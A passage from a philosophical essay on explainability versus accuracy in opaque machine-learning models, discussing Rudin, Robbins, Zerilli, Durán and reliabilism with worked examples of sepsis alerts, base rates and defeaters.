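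So medical explanations are often wrong, as London holds, but doctors can still use what they know to rule out bad patterns if they can see what a model relies on. This has limits because the additive model shows only associations, and doctors had to work out for themselves why asthma looked protective. London mentions a hospital model that associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of readmission. Staff could see that association without knowing what explained it or what to do about it.

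### How much harm a less accurate tool does

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". The phrase is harsh, but it can be justified when the simpler model is less accurate. If a group of hospitals treats 1,000 sepsis patients a year and replaces an alert that catches 80% of them with an explainable one that catches 78%, it misses 20 more people a year. Anyone who favours the explainable alert should be able to say how explainability benefits patients.

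However, a model that is accurate on average can still be less accurate for some groups. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) discusses an algorithm that beats dermatologists at recognising cancerous moles but performs poorly on dark skin. A hospital can discover this without an explanation by measuring accuracy separately for patients with different skin tones. The philosopher Maya Krishnan similarly argues that the distribution of a model's results is enough to reveal discrimination in general.

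Measuring accuracy by group would have missed the problem with asthma, because the predictions for asthmatic patients were accurate. This method shows when a model predicts poorly for some people, but not when it predicts something other than what the decision about them depends on.

The argument also assumes that a more accurate tool leads to more accurate decisions. Buijsman disputes this because people may follow a system when it is wrong and ignore it when it is right. Experiments on human oversight are needed to measure how much accuracy is lost this way. The stakes are also different outside medicine. A less accurate credit model mostly costs the lender money, which is easier to weigh against an applicant's interest in knowing why she was refused.

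### Whether explainability costs accuracy

London's argument matters in practice only if hospitals must choose between accuracy and explainability. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that they always must. The claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age, blood pressure or number of arrests. Rudin writes that logistic regression and short lists of rules often perform about as well as deep neural networks if analysts prepare such data well.

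Rudin's own experience predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid supports this. The data included free-text repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its models and finding errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, a benefit that a comparison on a fixed data set leaves out. After several rounds of corrections, the most accurate models used only a small number of meaningful inputs.

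Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, predicts equally well. More inputs also create more chances for data entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

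However, COMPAS is weak evidence about deep networks. It is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and its formula may not be especially complex. Rudin's broader and more relevant finding is that interpretable methods predict re-arrest about as accurately as standard machine-learning methods across many types of crime.

In medicine the results are a little more mixed. Caruana and colleagues observe that logistic regression and single decision trees are often significantly less accurate than neural networks and large collections of trees. Additive models seem to recover most of the loss. Caruana describes them in *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare* as "often as accurate as full complexity models". So a hospital that finds logistic regression inadequate can try other interpretable models before turning to an opaque one.

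Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that a simple model can be accurate. For many data sets, a large number of quite different models fit almost equally well. The larger that set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. But such a model is likely, not certain, to exist, and it may be hard to find.

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, accept much of this but defend a more limited trade-off, in which better performance on some real tasks necessarily means less explainability. Their best examples are images and language. In a scan, the evidence for a tumour lies in how thousands of pixels relate to one another, since a single pixel means nothing by itself. Engineers spent decades designing features by hand for computers to look for in images, such as edges and textures, but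 networks that learned their own features then performed better.

Crook and colleagues suggest that large language models, too, write coherent text because they have learned dependencies between words that nobody can state simply. Their case has grown stronger since 2023, as the leading language models of 2026 are still very large neural networks, and no model simple enough for a person to follow performs nearly as well.

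Rudin argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability even into a vision network without losing accuracy. That may make the network easier to check, but a radiologist still could not work through it step by step, the way a judge could work through three rules about age and past crimes.

Buijsman (2026) cites four studies from 2020 to 2022 that found no clear inverse relation between measures of explainability and accuracy. These count against the assumption that a more opaque model must be more accurate. They do not refute Crook and colleagues, because the most accurate model for reading one kind of scan may still be opaque even if there is no overall pattern across many models and tasks.

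The fourth premise is therefore doubtful for tabular data and well supported for images and free text. Sepsis alerts fall somewhere between, because their inputs are mostly vital signs and laboratory results in tables, which favours Rudin's position, but the Duke network also uses how those values change from hour to hour. The first version of Epic's model was interpretable in form yet missed most cases in Houston, so an interpretable form does not guarantee good performance. However, one poor model's failure is not evidence that a good interpretable model is impossible.

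To find out whether a neural network is more accurate than an interpretable model, developers can build the best interpretable model they can and test both on the same patients. They have little incentive to do this. Rudin points out that companies can charge for the predictions of a secret model, while a model made of three published rules would earn them nothing, and that universities train researchers in deep learning rather than in interpretable methods. The lack of an interpretable alternative may result from these incentives rather than from anything in the data. A hospital that buys an opaque model for tabular data should ask the seller for this comparison.

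### Robbins's dilemma

Robbins asks what anyone could do with an explanation if the seller supplied one with every output. On this view, explanations are meant to give people control. Someone who can see which considerations led to an output can accept, challenge or overrule it, but only if she can tell good considerations from bad ones.

Robbins imagines a bank whose model explains its loan decisions. The loan officer should throw out a decision to reject an applicant because she is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. The officer can let stand a decision to accept an applicant because she has little debt compared with her savings and a high income compared with her rent. But a bank that already knows which considerations are acceptable could write them into an ordinary program without machine learning. If nobody knows which considerations are acceptable,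 the explanation is hard to use. A doctor who learned that a diagnosis depended on the exact colour of the patient's eyes could not tell whether that was a good reason.

Robbins concludes that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, not on the system that makes it. Refusing a loan requires reasons, so in Robbins's view banks should not leave that decision to machine learning, however accurate it is. Many other decisions don't require reasons, and Robbins welcomes the use of opaque models for those.

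Machine learning can still be useful when the acceptable reasons for a decision are already listed. A lender may be certain that income, debts and missed payments are proper things to consider but not know whether two missed payments should count for more than a 10% drop in income. A training procedure can learn the answer from thousands of past loans. A logistic regression restricted to those three inputs is still machine learning, and the lender can explain what it does. Similarly, nobody would be surprised that age and past crimes matter in Rudin's three-rule model, but an algorithm had to find the rules.

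People can also recognise a bad reason without having listed the good ones. When people in the pneumonia study saw the rule that asthma lowers the risk, they knew something was wrong, and no one needed to have written down beforehand that such a rule was unacceptable.

The eye-colour case is more troublesome. Robbins accepts that such an explanation could prompt research and that doctors could use the new factor if it proved reliable. This would help later patients, but a doctor who has to decide today still cannot judge the reason she is given.

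Explanations are least useful where opaque models have the best claim to superior accuracy. If a network outperforms every interpretable model because it detects patterns that nobody has words for, a faithful account of those patterns will mean little to a reader. If the data contain no such patterns, an interpretable model will probably do as well, so there is less reason to use the network. A requirement to explain each output is therefore easiest to justify for tabular data, where developers can often meet it by using an interpretable model. For medical scans, the requirement may reduce accuracy and give the doctor little she can use.

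Robbins's examples of decisions that need no explanation also deserve some caution. One is the mole classifier, because a positive result leads only to a biopsy, which confirms or rules out cancer. But a false negative leads to no biopsy, and the cancer goes undiagnosed. Another is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Robbins cites an accuracy of 93%, compared with 73% for human operators, and says the software detects cardiac arrest 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins argues that it can do no harm, since the operator might have missed the same cases without it. In a footnote, Robbins concedes that operators may come to treat the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, a risk that sepsis alerts also carry. Whether a decision can go without an explanation depends on both false positives and false negatives, and on what people do when the system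 raises no alert.

### The charge of a double standard

London compares the clinician's brain to an opaque neural network that nobody asks to explain itself. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, turn this comparison into a general objection. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates their argument as two premises and a conclusion:

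1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. Therefore, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.

For the first premise, Zerilli and colleagues cite research showing that people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A lending officer may decide in a few seconds because an applicant is well dressed. Publicity about a case can sway judges as well as jurors, even when they try hard to ignore it. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, so this part of a judge's reasoning gets little scrutiny. This evidence shows that people's stated reasons can differ from the real causes of their decisions, but not how often they differ, or that explanations of machine outputs are any more accurate.

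Zerilli and colleagues still want machines to give explanations, but of the kind that people give. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. Saying that Mary stayed in on a Saturday night because she is saving for a house explains her behaviour without describing her neurons. An explanation of a machine's output should likewise set out which factors counted, or what would have changed the result. For example, a driver might learn that she would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

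Zerilli and colleagues object to demands like that of a British House of Lords committee, which in 2018 wanted to delay the use of neural networks in decisions with a substantial impact on people's lives until the networks could supply "a full and satisfactory explanation". Their objection works against anyone who insists on seeing a system's inner workings because human decision-makers supposedly reveal theirs. It does not apply to the European court's ruling on credit scores, because the court required something close to what Zerilli and colleagues recommend.

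*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) argues that explaining a machine's behaviour by its "beliefs" and "decisions" is sometimes not enough. In the Lion Air crash that killed 189 people on a Boeing 737 Max, a faulty sensor gave the wrong angle for the aircraft, and the control software, which relied heavily on that one sensor, pushed the nose down. An investigator needs to know that the design let a single broken sensor bring down an aircraft, and would not learn this from being told that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to correct it. Engineers can change such a design in a way that nobody can change a pilot's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people bear more responsibility for how a machine decides than for how another person does, and should by default hold the machine to a higher standard.

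This reply still holds, but it supports a particular kind of transparency, in which a system's makers must document its design, keep records and let investigators examine it after a failure. It does not show that a physician needs an explanation of every score. The example also makes the case for machines look stronger than it is, because investigators could trace the fault to a design choice that people understood. They would learn much less from knowing how many layers a neural network has.

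Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some systems have no reasons to report. They imagine an image classifier that relies on a quantity such as x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅, where each x is the colour value of one pixel. No everyday belief corresponds to that formula, so any explanation in ordinary terms is an approximation that nobody can check against the actual calculation. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that such an approximation can often serve its purpose if it tracks how the system behaves, even if it does not describe how the system calculates. That is a reasonable standard when someone has measured how well the explanation tracks the system. Where no explanation passes such a test, Günther and Kasirzadeh have shown that the remedy Zerilli and colleagues propose is not available. They have not shown that hospitals should give up the classifier, which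 would require answering London's point about the patients whose disease it detects.

The philosopher Uwe Peters argues that giving a reason for a decision affects how people decide later. A manager who rejects an applicant for lack of experience commits herself to that reason. Colleagues will call her inconsistent if she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, and because she expects this, she tends to keep her later decisions in line with what she said. A post hoc explanation of a neural network has no such effect, because the program that produces the explanation does not alter the network.

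Peters draws on "choice blindness" experiments, in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters then secretly swapped the pictures and asked participants to justify their choice. Many did not notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Zerilli's side of the debate takes this as proof that people do not know their own reasons. But when the participants chose again later, they tended to pick the face they had defended. In a similar experiment on political statements, participants still held their changed opinions a week later, especially if they had given reasons for them.

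Peters has identified a real difference, but it helps with future decisions more than past ones. If a manager turned someone down out of prejudice and then cited experience, her new commitment to experience does nothing for the person she rejected. The experiments, which concern faces and opinions, show that people can keep to reasons they invented, and this is not always good. A network with fixed weights is also consistent, in that it normally gives the same score whenever it receives the same record. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than machine ones, particularly where colleagues check each other's reasoning, and that claim holds. It also gives reason for caution, since people who hear a machine's output explained in human terms may assume that a commitment lies behind it.

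Hill accepts for the sake of argument that people are no more transparent than machines, but denies that this settles the matter, because human opacity is familiar. People's hidden processes evolved slowly, are much alike from one person to the next and go wrong in ways that others have learned to expect. AI systems come from different data and training goals, change quickly and can fail in ways no person would. Hill's most dramatic example is a future system that destroys humanity in pursuit of some trivial goal, but the point does not depend on it, since no human driver would have made the Tesla software's mistake about the moon.

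This is the strongest of the replies, because it holds even if Zerilli and colleagues are right about human reasoning. Hospitals have developed second opinions, shift limits and supervision through decades of experience with tired or overconfident doctors, but they have no comparable experience with a new network. Zerilli and colleagues could accept this and still hold their main principle, that the standard should depend on the stakes and not on who decides. The stakes are higher for a faulty model used in hundreds of hospitals than for one doctor, because the model can repeat the same unfamiliar error in all of them. But Hill's argument most directly supports longer testing, narrower use and closer monitoring. An explanation helps to the extent that it lets someone spot a strange failure before it does harm, as the readable rule about asthma did.

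## Whether a reliable model justifies belief in its output

London would let doctors rely on an opaque model once it has passed careful tests. This position assumes that good results on past patients give a doctor grounds to believe the output for the next patient, even though she cannot follow how the model produced it. Whether those results give her such grounds depends on what makes a belief justified, which philosophers have long disagreed about.

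Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. The believer does not have to understand the process. People can tell by looking that a door is closed, though few could explain how vision works. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, borrow an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. A novice and an expert bird-watcher both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, so only the expert's belief is justified, even if all she can say in its defence is that she knows birds. Smart and colleagues think a person is also justified in believing the output of a neural network trained on millions of bird pictures, because such a network is usually right about the kinds of birds in its training data.

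The main rival view, internalism, requires a believer to have reasons she can access herself. Suppose a physician follows a diagnostic program that a stranger installed on her computer. She knows nothing about the program, but it happens to be very accurate. A strict reliabilist has to count her beliefs as justified because the program is reliable. An internalist would call her reckless for trusting it, and most patients would probably agree.

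For opaque models, the two views differ less than they seem to. If the physician has read a good validation study, she has a reason to believe the output, and an internalist can accept that reason even though it isn't about the model's inner workings. She still lacks a reason based on this patient's condition. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that algorithms should provide reasons of this kind. They think that helping people understand why an algorithm's decision is correct would serve fairness, trust and the ability to challenge decisions better than openness about how the algorithm works.

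### Computational reliabilism

In 2018 Durán and Formanek applied reliabilism to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. They look for justification outside the calculation. Their definition of opacity might suggest that justification can only come from surveying every step, but then nobody could be justified in believing an opaque system's output. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, quote a version of the view in which a person's belief is justified if it results from a reliable computational process.

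Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend this to medicine. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff may believe that a dose is right because the system is reliable, and they can learn that it is reliable from four "reliability indicators":

- verification and validation, in which developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
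- robustness analysis, which helps researchers tell whether a result reflects core features of the model or comes from something like a poor simplification;
- a history of which methods of designing and running such systems have succeeded or failed;
- expert knowledge, meaning the judgement of specialists who evaluate the system.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations solve less than people expect. Suppose a network diagnoses skin cancer, and a second program produces a heat map of the parts of the mole that led to the diagnosis. The doctor now needs a reason to believe the heat map, and if the second program is opaque too, the doctor has the same problem with the heat map as with the diagnosis.

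This is a good reason not to trust a post hoc explanation without checking it. It does not apply to interpretable models, which need no second program. Durán and Jongsma also overlook that their remedy for the diagnosis could work for the explanation. If tests can show that an opaque network is reliable, other tests can show that an opaque explanation method is faithful. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) lists several, such as masking the features that an explanation highlights and checking whether the network then performs worse. Durán and Jongsma also seem undecided about transparency. They write that computational reliabilism does not require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a system is reliable. Their argument works better if transparency is one useful indicator of reliability among several.

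Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, sorts indicators of reliability into three groups. The first is technical performance, including accuracy, error handling and tolerance of new settings. The second is scientific practice, meaning how far experts have built accepted concepts and theories into the system. The third is social, and covers how other researchers test, debate and accept or reject the results. Durán illustrates the social group with BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and research papers and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and the team behind the proposal agreed that people with weakened immune systems should not take it. Durán counts this debate as an indicator because it helped establish when people could rely on the system's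 output.

Durán gives the indicators no fixed weights and does not say what to do when they conflict. Two hospitals could therefore examine the same evidence about a model and reach opposite conclusions without either misapplying the theory.

Schmidt and Blatt point out that computational reliabilism is no longer purely reliabilist. Strict reliabilism requires only that the process be reliable, whether or not anybody knows it, but Durán and Formanek also ask people to give explicit reasons for thinking it is reliable. This requirement makes sense as practical guidance, since a hospital cannot act on reliability it doesn't know about, but it concedes a good deal to the internalists. Schmidt and Blatt expect that for most users the accessible reason will be certification by someone else. Their example is a police officer who steers a robot through a suspected bomb laboratory. Hundreds of developers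 may have contributed to the robot's software, and the officer cannot check their work.

### The classifier of criminal faces

In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photos, about 730 of which showed people convicted of crimes or wanted by police. The network sorted faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" using features such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, the area under the ROC curve. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result did not come from fitting noise.

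The score means that if someone picks one photo at random from each group, the network will rate the "criminal" one as more criminal 95.4% of the time. Durán describes this as being right about 95% of the time, which is not quite accurate, because the share of people the network classifies correctly also depends on where its users set the cut-off and how many of the people it assesses are criminals.

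Durán (2023) argues in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* that no one is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of their face, however accurately the network classifies faces. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network uses neither these nor any accepted theory of crime. Durán calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis". Developers can also raise accuracy by choosing their data and settings carefully. Accurate predictions do not guarantee a true theory, since Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move.

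Durán is right to reject the classifier, but these reasons are odd for a reliabilist. Someone who used Ptolemy's tables to find Mars in the sky was justified in believing they would work, even though the theory behind them was false. If the network did give true answers about nearly everyone, a reliabilist would have to accept that belief in those answers was justified too. A strict demand for theory would also exclude any opaque model that finds a real pattern nobody has explained yet. Durán avoids this by letting researchers accept such an output after assessing it in other ways, such as through clinical trials of a drug.

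A simpler objection is that Wu and Zhang did not show that their network can detect criminality. The test with random labels suggests that the two sets of photos differed systematically, but not that the difference had anything to do with crime. It could have come from how the researchers assembled the photos, in which case it would disappear in another collection. Durán also doubts that the accuracy would hold for a larger and more diverse set. Theory is evidence about reliability here, because nothing known about crime suggests that reading faces would keep working on other photos.

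*From understanding to justifying*, which Durán co-wrote, reaches the opposite conclusion about AI systems that compare faces or voices as forensic evidence. Two photos either show the same person or they don't, and developers can test a system on people whose identity they already know. No comparable set of known answers exists for criminal character.

### Justification and discrimination without interpretability

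In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) questions whether there is a black box problem at all. Krishnan argues that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning for algorithms, so it is hard to say when a technical method has made one interpretable. Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified belief or freedom from discrimination, and that treating it as the goal mistakes one possible solution for the problem.

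When a model is opaque, reliabilists recommend testing it on cases with known answers to determine whether belief in its output is justified. Users can also check for discrimination by examining the model's results. Suppose a bank's model approves 70% of white applicants but only 50% of Black applicants with similar incomes and debts. The bank can find this disparity in its own records without opening the model, and then investigate it.

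An explanation might even hide a model's racial bias. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, notes that a model with no data on race can still combine an applicant's postcode and university into what amounts to a judgement based on race. A list of the factors behind a refusal would include the postcode and the university, which might both look harmless, but a comparison of approval rates between racial groups would show their effect.

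However, the bank can only compare groups that it has recorded and thought of comparing. If it holds no data on disability, it cannot check whether the model disadvantages disabled applicants. The bank may also know that a disparity exists without knowing its cause. Peters notes that some post hoc methods estimate how much each input contributed to an output, which lets developers assess whether features such as race or gender unduly affected it. This is consistent with Krishnan's claim, which is only that detecting discrimination does not require interpretability, but a bank may well need some interpretability to repair its model.

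### Explanation or validation

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) contrasts two positions on medical AI. On the Explanation View, a clinician is justified in using an opaque output only if someone offers her a post hoc explanation that enables her to understand why the system produced it. On the Validation View, it is enough that the system has met the safety and reliability standards for drugs and medical devices. The two views conflict when a system has met those standards but nobody can explain its output.

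Critics of the Explanation View say that a heat map of a lung scan shows where the system found something important but not what it found there. The clinician is likely to assume that it found what she would have looked for herself. An explanation may also give a plausible rationale that played no part in producing the output. Holm replies that simplified models can still explain. The ideal gas law is not exactly true of any gas, but it helps people understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. The comparison sets a high standard, though, because scientists know when the gas law is accurate. Holm accepts that explanation methods do not yet meet that standard but thinks it is too early to assume that they cannot.

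Holm's main argument against relying on validation alone comes from shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient deliberate together using the best available evidence. If an opaque system ranks removal of both breasts first among treatments for a woman with breast cancer, her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate and list the side effects, but not why this operation is likely to work better than the alternatives. Holm thinks that is not enough for such a decision. But Holm grants that the doctor may have good reason to think the system is right, and that validation alone may justify using some other outputs.

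So the example is more about how to use an output than whether to believe it. The woman also may not need an explanation of the model. She would probably want to know how patients with her kind of tumour fare after each operation, how certain the figures are and what living with the consequences is like. Clinical studies can provide much of that information. Durán and Jongsma suggest that such a system should rank several suitable treatments instead of recommending one, and that the physician should explain what each would mean for the patient. Holm's worry is harder to answer if the ranking depends on a pattern that only the network has found, because the doctor then has no separate evidence to discuss with the patient and can offer only the system's track record.

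### The model as an expert

Patients believe doctors whose reasoning they cannot follow, and Ross proposes that users of opaque AI could be in a similar position with a model. Ross draws on the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued in 1985 that a layperson can be justified in believing an expert without having examined the evidence or being able to understand it. The layperson needs good reason to think that the expert has good reasons. Institutions such as medical boards, which license doctors and can withdraw the licence, help to provide this, and people can also check whether independent experts agree.

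Adapting Hardwig's conditions, Ross would let people defer to an opaque model on a serious matter if:

1. neither people nor transparent models have performed the task on the scale required;
2. transparent models could not practically perform it;
3. nobody can explain the opaque model satisfactorily in the time available.

Ross accepts that these conditions would rule out many current uses. Rudin reports that a three-rule model predicts re-arrest as well as COMPAS does. If that is right, COMPAS fails the second condition.

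The comparison with human experts is weak because other doctors can follow much of a doctor's reasoning, even if her patient cannot. A medical board can ask a candidate why she ruled out a diagnosis and judge the answer. If even a network's developers cannot follow its reasoning, a certifying body has to rely mostly on test results. Ross admits that the institutions for certifying AI are young and that people have had little time to learn which of them to trust. One tentative suggestion is to count a network's training epochs as a substitute for years of experience. But an epoch is one pass through the training data, so more epochs may only mean that the network has seen the same patients more times.

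Ross also suggests building several models with different designs, training them on different data and checking whether they agree. This would catch some errors, but the pneumonia study shows how it could fail. Several kinds of model apparently learned that asthma protects patients, because all of them learned from the same records. Records from other hospitals would not have helped if those hospitals had treated asthmatic patients just as aggressively. Agreement between models is strong evidence only when their errors have different causes.

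The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen objects that trust in science depends on people who can take responsibility for how they reached their conclusions. She argues that nobody can do this when a model is opaque. Peters replies, much as Zerilli and colleagues do, that human minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on a scan and describe her training and record, but she cannot be sure that nothing else influenced her. Peters argues that if this is enough for her colleagues, similar support from developers should also be enough. But developers must test and monitor their models and work with scientific experts. They must also supply explanations that are understandable and sufficiently faithful, a condition that a reliabilist would not impose.

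### What 95% reliable means

A model's reliability depends on which cases it is used on and which output it gives, though all of these arguments treat it as a single figure. In an invented example, a hospital's alert for a serious infection has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. On a general ward, 2% of patients are infected. Out of 1,000 patients, 20 have the infection and the alert flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 who don't have it. The alert is right about 949 patients, or 94.9%, but only 18 of its 67 alarms are true. In intensive care, where 20% of patients are infected, a much larger share of its alarms are true, but it is slightly more likely to be wrong about a patient it doesn't flag.

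| Out of 1,000 patients | General ward | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Infected patients | 20 | 200 |
| True alarms | 18 | 180 |
| False alarms | 49 | 40 |
| Outputs that are correct | 94.9% | 94.0% |
| Alarms that are correct | 27% | 82% |
| Patients without an alarm who are free of infection | 99.8% | 97.4% |

Suppose the alert flags a patient on the general ward and the physician believes that he is infected. The process behind her belief could be described as "believing what the alert indicates", which is right 94.9% of the time, or as "believing the alert's alarms", which is right 27% of the time on this ward. The same belief seems justified on the first description and unjustified on the second.

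Reliabilists face the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set out in a 1998 paper. The process that produces a belief belongs to many types at once, some broad and some narrow, and reliabilists need a principled way to choose which type to use when measuring reliability. The broadest types group together cases that have little in common. The narrowest type contains only the case at hand, so its reliability is 100% if the belief is true and 0% if it is false.

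Durán follows the philosopher William Alston in defining a reliable instrument as one that would usually work "over an appropriate range of cases". This definition leaves open the difficult question of which range is appropriate. Durán adds that a system may be only locally reliable. For example, IBM's Watson for Oncology had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched, or came close to, the local clinicians' best diagnosis.

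The physician can settle part of the question. She already knows that there was an alarm, so she should use the share of alarms that were correct on her own ward, for patients as much like this one as the records allow. The overall accuracy of 94.9% is no use to her because most of it comes from patients who correctly triggered no alarm. A program that never raised an alarm would have an even higher accuracy on this ward, at 98%.

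She can narrow the group only so far. Suppose 12 of last year's alarms were for dialysis patients and 6 of those were true. That is 50%, but with so few cases the real rate could easily be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. The figure for the whole ward is more precise but may not apply to dialysis patients. Neither reliabilism nor statistics provides a rule that removes this trade-off. A mismatch between groups is also why the photo classifier's score is so uninformative. More than a third of the photos came from the "criminal" group, but the share would be far lower in a random crowd, so far more of the accusations would be false.

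Schmidt and Blatt add that the belief-forming process includes the person. They describe a robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced user may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Only the second user forms beliefs reliably, although both see the same output. Likewise, a physician who believes every alarm uses a different process from one who examines the patient first, even if they work on the same ward, and testing the software alone doesn't measure how reliable either process is.

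It is also unclear how reliable a process must be to justify belief. Schmidt and Blatt require at least that it produce more true beliefs than false ones, and argue that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes. The belief that a flagged patient on the general ward is infected fails even this minimum. The belief that an unflagged patient is free of infection is right 99.8% of the time, but 2 of the 933 unflagged patients are infected and could die. One can follow Schmidt and Blatt and say that 99.8% may be too low for justified belief when lives are at stake, or say that the belief is justified but the physician should still watch for symptoms. The second option is easier to work with because it lets a doctor and a hospital accountant agree about the risk even though they have different things to lose.

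### When new information removes the justification

On the general ward, the physician is justified in believing that a flagged patient has about a 27% chance of infection, but she can lose that justification if she learns more. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes this possibility in its definition of computational reliabilism, on which a process's reliability gives a person "defeasible reasons", meaning reasons that other information can override, to use its outputs in action and further deliberation. Such information, called a defeater, either suggests that the belief is false or casts doubt on its source.

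A change in the patient population is a reason to doubt the alert. If the only change is that infections become more common, the hospital can use simple arithmetic to update the 27% of alarms that are true. A change in the patients themselves is harder to correct for. Suppose a winter virus gives many people fever and a fast pulse, and the alert's specificity drops from 95% to 85%. It now flags 147 of 980 uninfected patients, so only 18 of its 165 alarms, or 11%, are true. The hospital can't calculate this from the old figures, and until it collects new ones, a physician who knows about the virus should not believe the 27%.

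Smart and colleagues warn anyone who adopts reliabilism to keep checking whether a model still fits the people it serves. The usual remedy for declining performance is to update the model, but Hatherley (2025) argues in *A moving target in AI-assisted decisionmaking* that updates create another kind of opacity. After an update, a physician who has learned over several months when to trust an alert may find her experience out of date and be unable to tell how the model has changed.

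Knowing that a model performs poorly for a subgroup is also a reason to doubt its output, but only for patients in that subgroup. Say the alert's sensitivity is 50% for people taking steroids, which can mask signs of infection. If 2% of them are infected, then among 1,000 such patients the alert misses 10 of the 20 infections. About 1.1% of the unflagged patients in this group have the infection, compared with 0.2% of unflagged patients on the ward as a whole. The absence of an alert should therefore reassure the physician much less if the patient takes steroids. She can learn this from the model's test results alone, without knowing why it performs worse for these patients.

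Contrary evidence at the bedside suggests that the belief itself is false. Suppose the alert flags a patient, but a quick blood test comes back normal. Suppose also that the test is normal in 10% of infected patients and 80% of uninfected ones, and that its errors are unrelated to the alert's. About 2 of the 18 true alarms and 39 of the 49 false alarms would then have a normal test, so the chance of infection falls from 27% to about 4%. In intensive care, the same result would lower it from 82% to 36%, which is still high.

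This calculation is wrong if the model has already used the blood test. The score would then reflect the normal result, and the physician would be counting it twice. She could see how much the test had contributed if the model were a weighted sum, but not if it is an opaque network. The hospital could still look up how often flagged patients with a normal test turned out to be infected. Opacity matters here because the physician has to combine the output with other evidence, which she rarely needs to do with a thermometer reading.

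Opacity can also prevent people from finding defeaters. In the pneumonia study, anyone who read the rule about asthma had a reason to distrust the model. Someone who used only the neural network would have had no such reason, so on a simple reliabilist view her belief would have remained justified because she did not know about the rule. Grote similarly argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem partly because it can undermine efforts to ensure that they work in new settings.

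Reliabilists can reply with a condition from Alvin Goldman, who gave the theory its classic form in 1979. He added that a belief is not justified if the person had another reliable process available that would have led her to give the belief up. A hospital that could audit its alert every month but never does cannot defend itself by saying it knew of no problems. Under this condition, users of opaque models must look for defeaters through subgroup tests, monitoring and perhaps comparison with an interpretable model trained on the same data. This is substantial work and may require some of the interpretability that reliabilists hoped to do without.

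### From believing an output to acting on it

Smart and colleagues accept that a reliable model can justify belief in its output, and think calls for explainability may be misplaced when belief is the only concern. But they deny that reliability can morally justify a decision with serious consequences for someone. Moral justification requires that people can contest the decision and that someone is accountable for it. A prisoner with a high risk score cannot tell the model about extenuating circumstances. The model may support a claim about the re-arrest rate among 10,000 prisoners, but not about why this prisoner would be re-arrested. Smart and colleagues therefore want carefully designed human procedures, which they call a moral "wrapper", around a model's outputs.

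Much of this applies to models that anyone can read. A three-rule model based on age and past crimes would also ignore the prisoner's circumstances and judge him by the group he belongs to. He needs a hearing before someone who can depart from the score. Opacity adds a narrower problem, which is that he will struggle to show that the score itself was wrong in his case.

Durán and Jongsma defend reliabilism, but they hold that a justified belief in an output is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it. Their example is an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some physicians would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the output and are trying to keep the baby safe. Holm makes a similar point about a patient called Hannah, who might reject the treatment with the best statistics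 because it would stop her from doing something she loves.

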